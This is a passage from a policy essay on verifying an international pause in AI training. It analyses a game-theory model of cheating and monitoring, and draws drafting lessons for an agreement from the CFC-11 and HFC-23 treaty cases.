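Gan also assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a cheat could catch up. A follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years in. Monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project within 12 months has only about a 17 per cent chance of finding it within 5.7 months. The countries could pay for more monitoring, but eventually it would cost more than the pause was worth to them. In the example, that point comes after about 19 months, or 32 months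 if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success, although in the example the original leader still reaches the most advanced stage first once it restarts. If only finishing first were decisive, the follower would not win by advancing secretly. Someone who casts China as the follower should therefore worry about American cheating too, since the leader starts closer to the most advanced stage.

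The belief that a decisive lead is possible could also prevent an agreement. Daley points out that a country expecting to win such a lead would have little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

### Lessons for the text of an agreement

The CFC-11 case shows the value of measurements taken outside China, like those from South Korea and Japan. For AI, the equivalents are satellite images and the sales records of foreign chip and equipment makers. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so foreign records should cover many of its best chips, apart from smuggled ones. These records will become less useful as China's own chip industry grows. The CFC-11 case also supports tracking a scarce ingredient, as China did with carbon tetrachloride. For AI that ingredient is chips, and it should be easier to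 watch a few chip factories than every building that might hold computers.

The HFC-23 case shows why an agreement needs precise wording. China can defend high emissions because the treaty requires destruction only "to the extent practicable", and the Shenzhen understanding's reference to "major" military decisions is similarly open to interpretation. A cap on training should specify which chips it covers, how much computation it allows, and how to add up work that a developer spreads across several sites. But precise limits go out of date. Better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computation, and Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without another training run. The agreement therefore needs a process for revising its limits, like the one Montreal Protocol members used to add HFCs in 2016.

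The history of HFC-23 also supports paying for compliance, provided the money depends on results, as the carbon credits did. An AI fund could pay for monitoring equipment and continue paying only while inspectors confirmed that the equipment worked. It should not reward a government again for a promise that government has already made, as Washington did when it repeatedly lifted missile sanctions. Money would do little to stop a state that wanted a secret lead, because no plausible payment would match the value of that lead.

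Each government should name the bodies responsible for chip records, inspections and incident reports. In the CFC-11 case, it is still unclear whether the warnings from Shandong reached senior officials in Beijing. If the agreement named an office that had to receive such warnings, Beijing could not easily claim ignorance later. China's civil nuclear industry offers a precedent. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how international inspectors there work with two named bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Neither is independent of the Communist Party, but foreign inspectors know whom to ask. Military sites would need their own named body, because a civilian regulator probably could not grant access to them.

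The parties should also agree in advance how to respond to a breach, and no response should depend on the accused country's consent. The Security Council planned to tighten North Korea's oil limits if it tested another long-range missile, but the plan failed because China and Russia could veto it. An AI agreement could let the other side resume its own training after a serious breach. This threat is believable in Gan's example because restarting is worth 1 to the wronged country, while waiting is worth only 0.6. For weaker evidence, such as an unexplained gap in a site's records, the agreement could set smaller steps, starting with an inspection within a fixed number of days.
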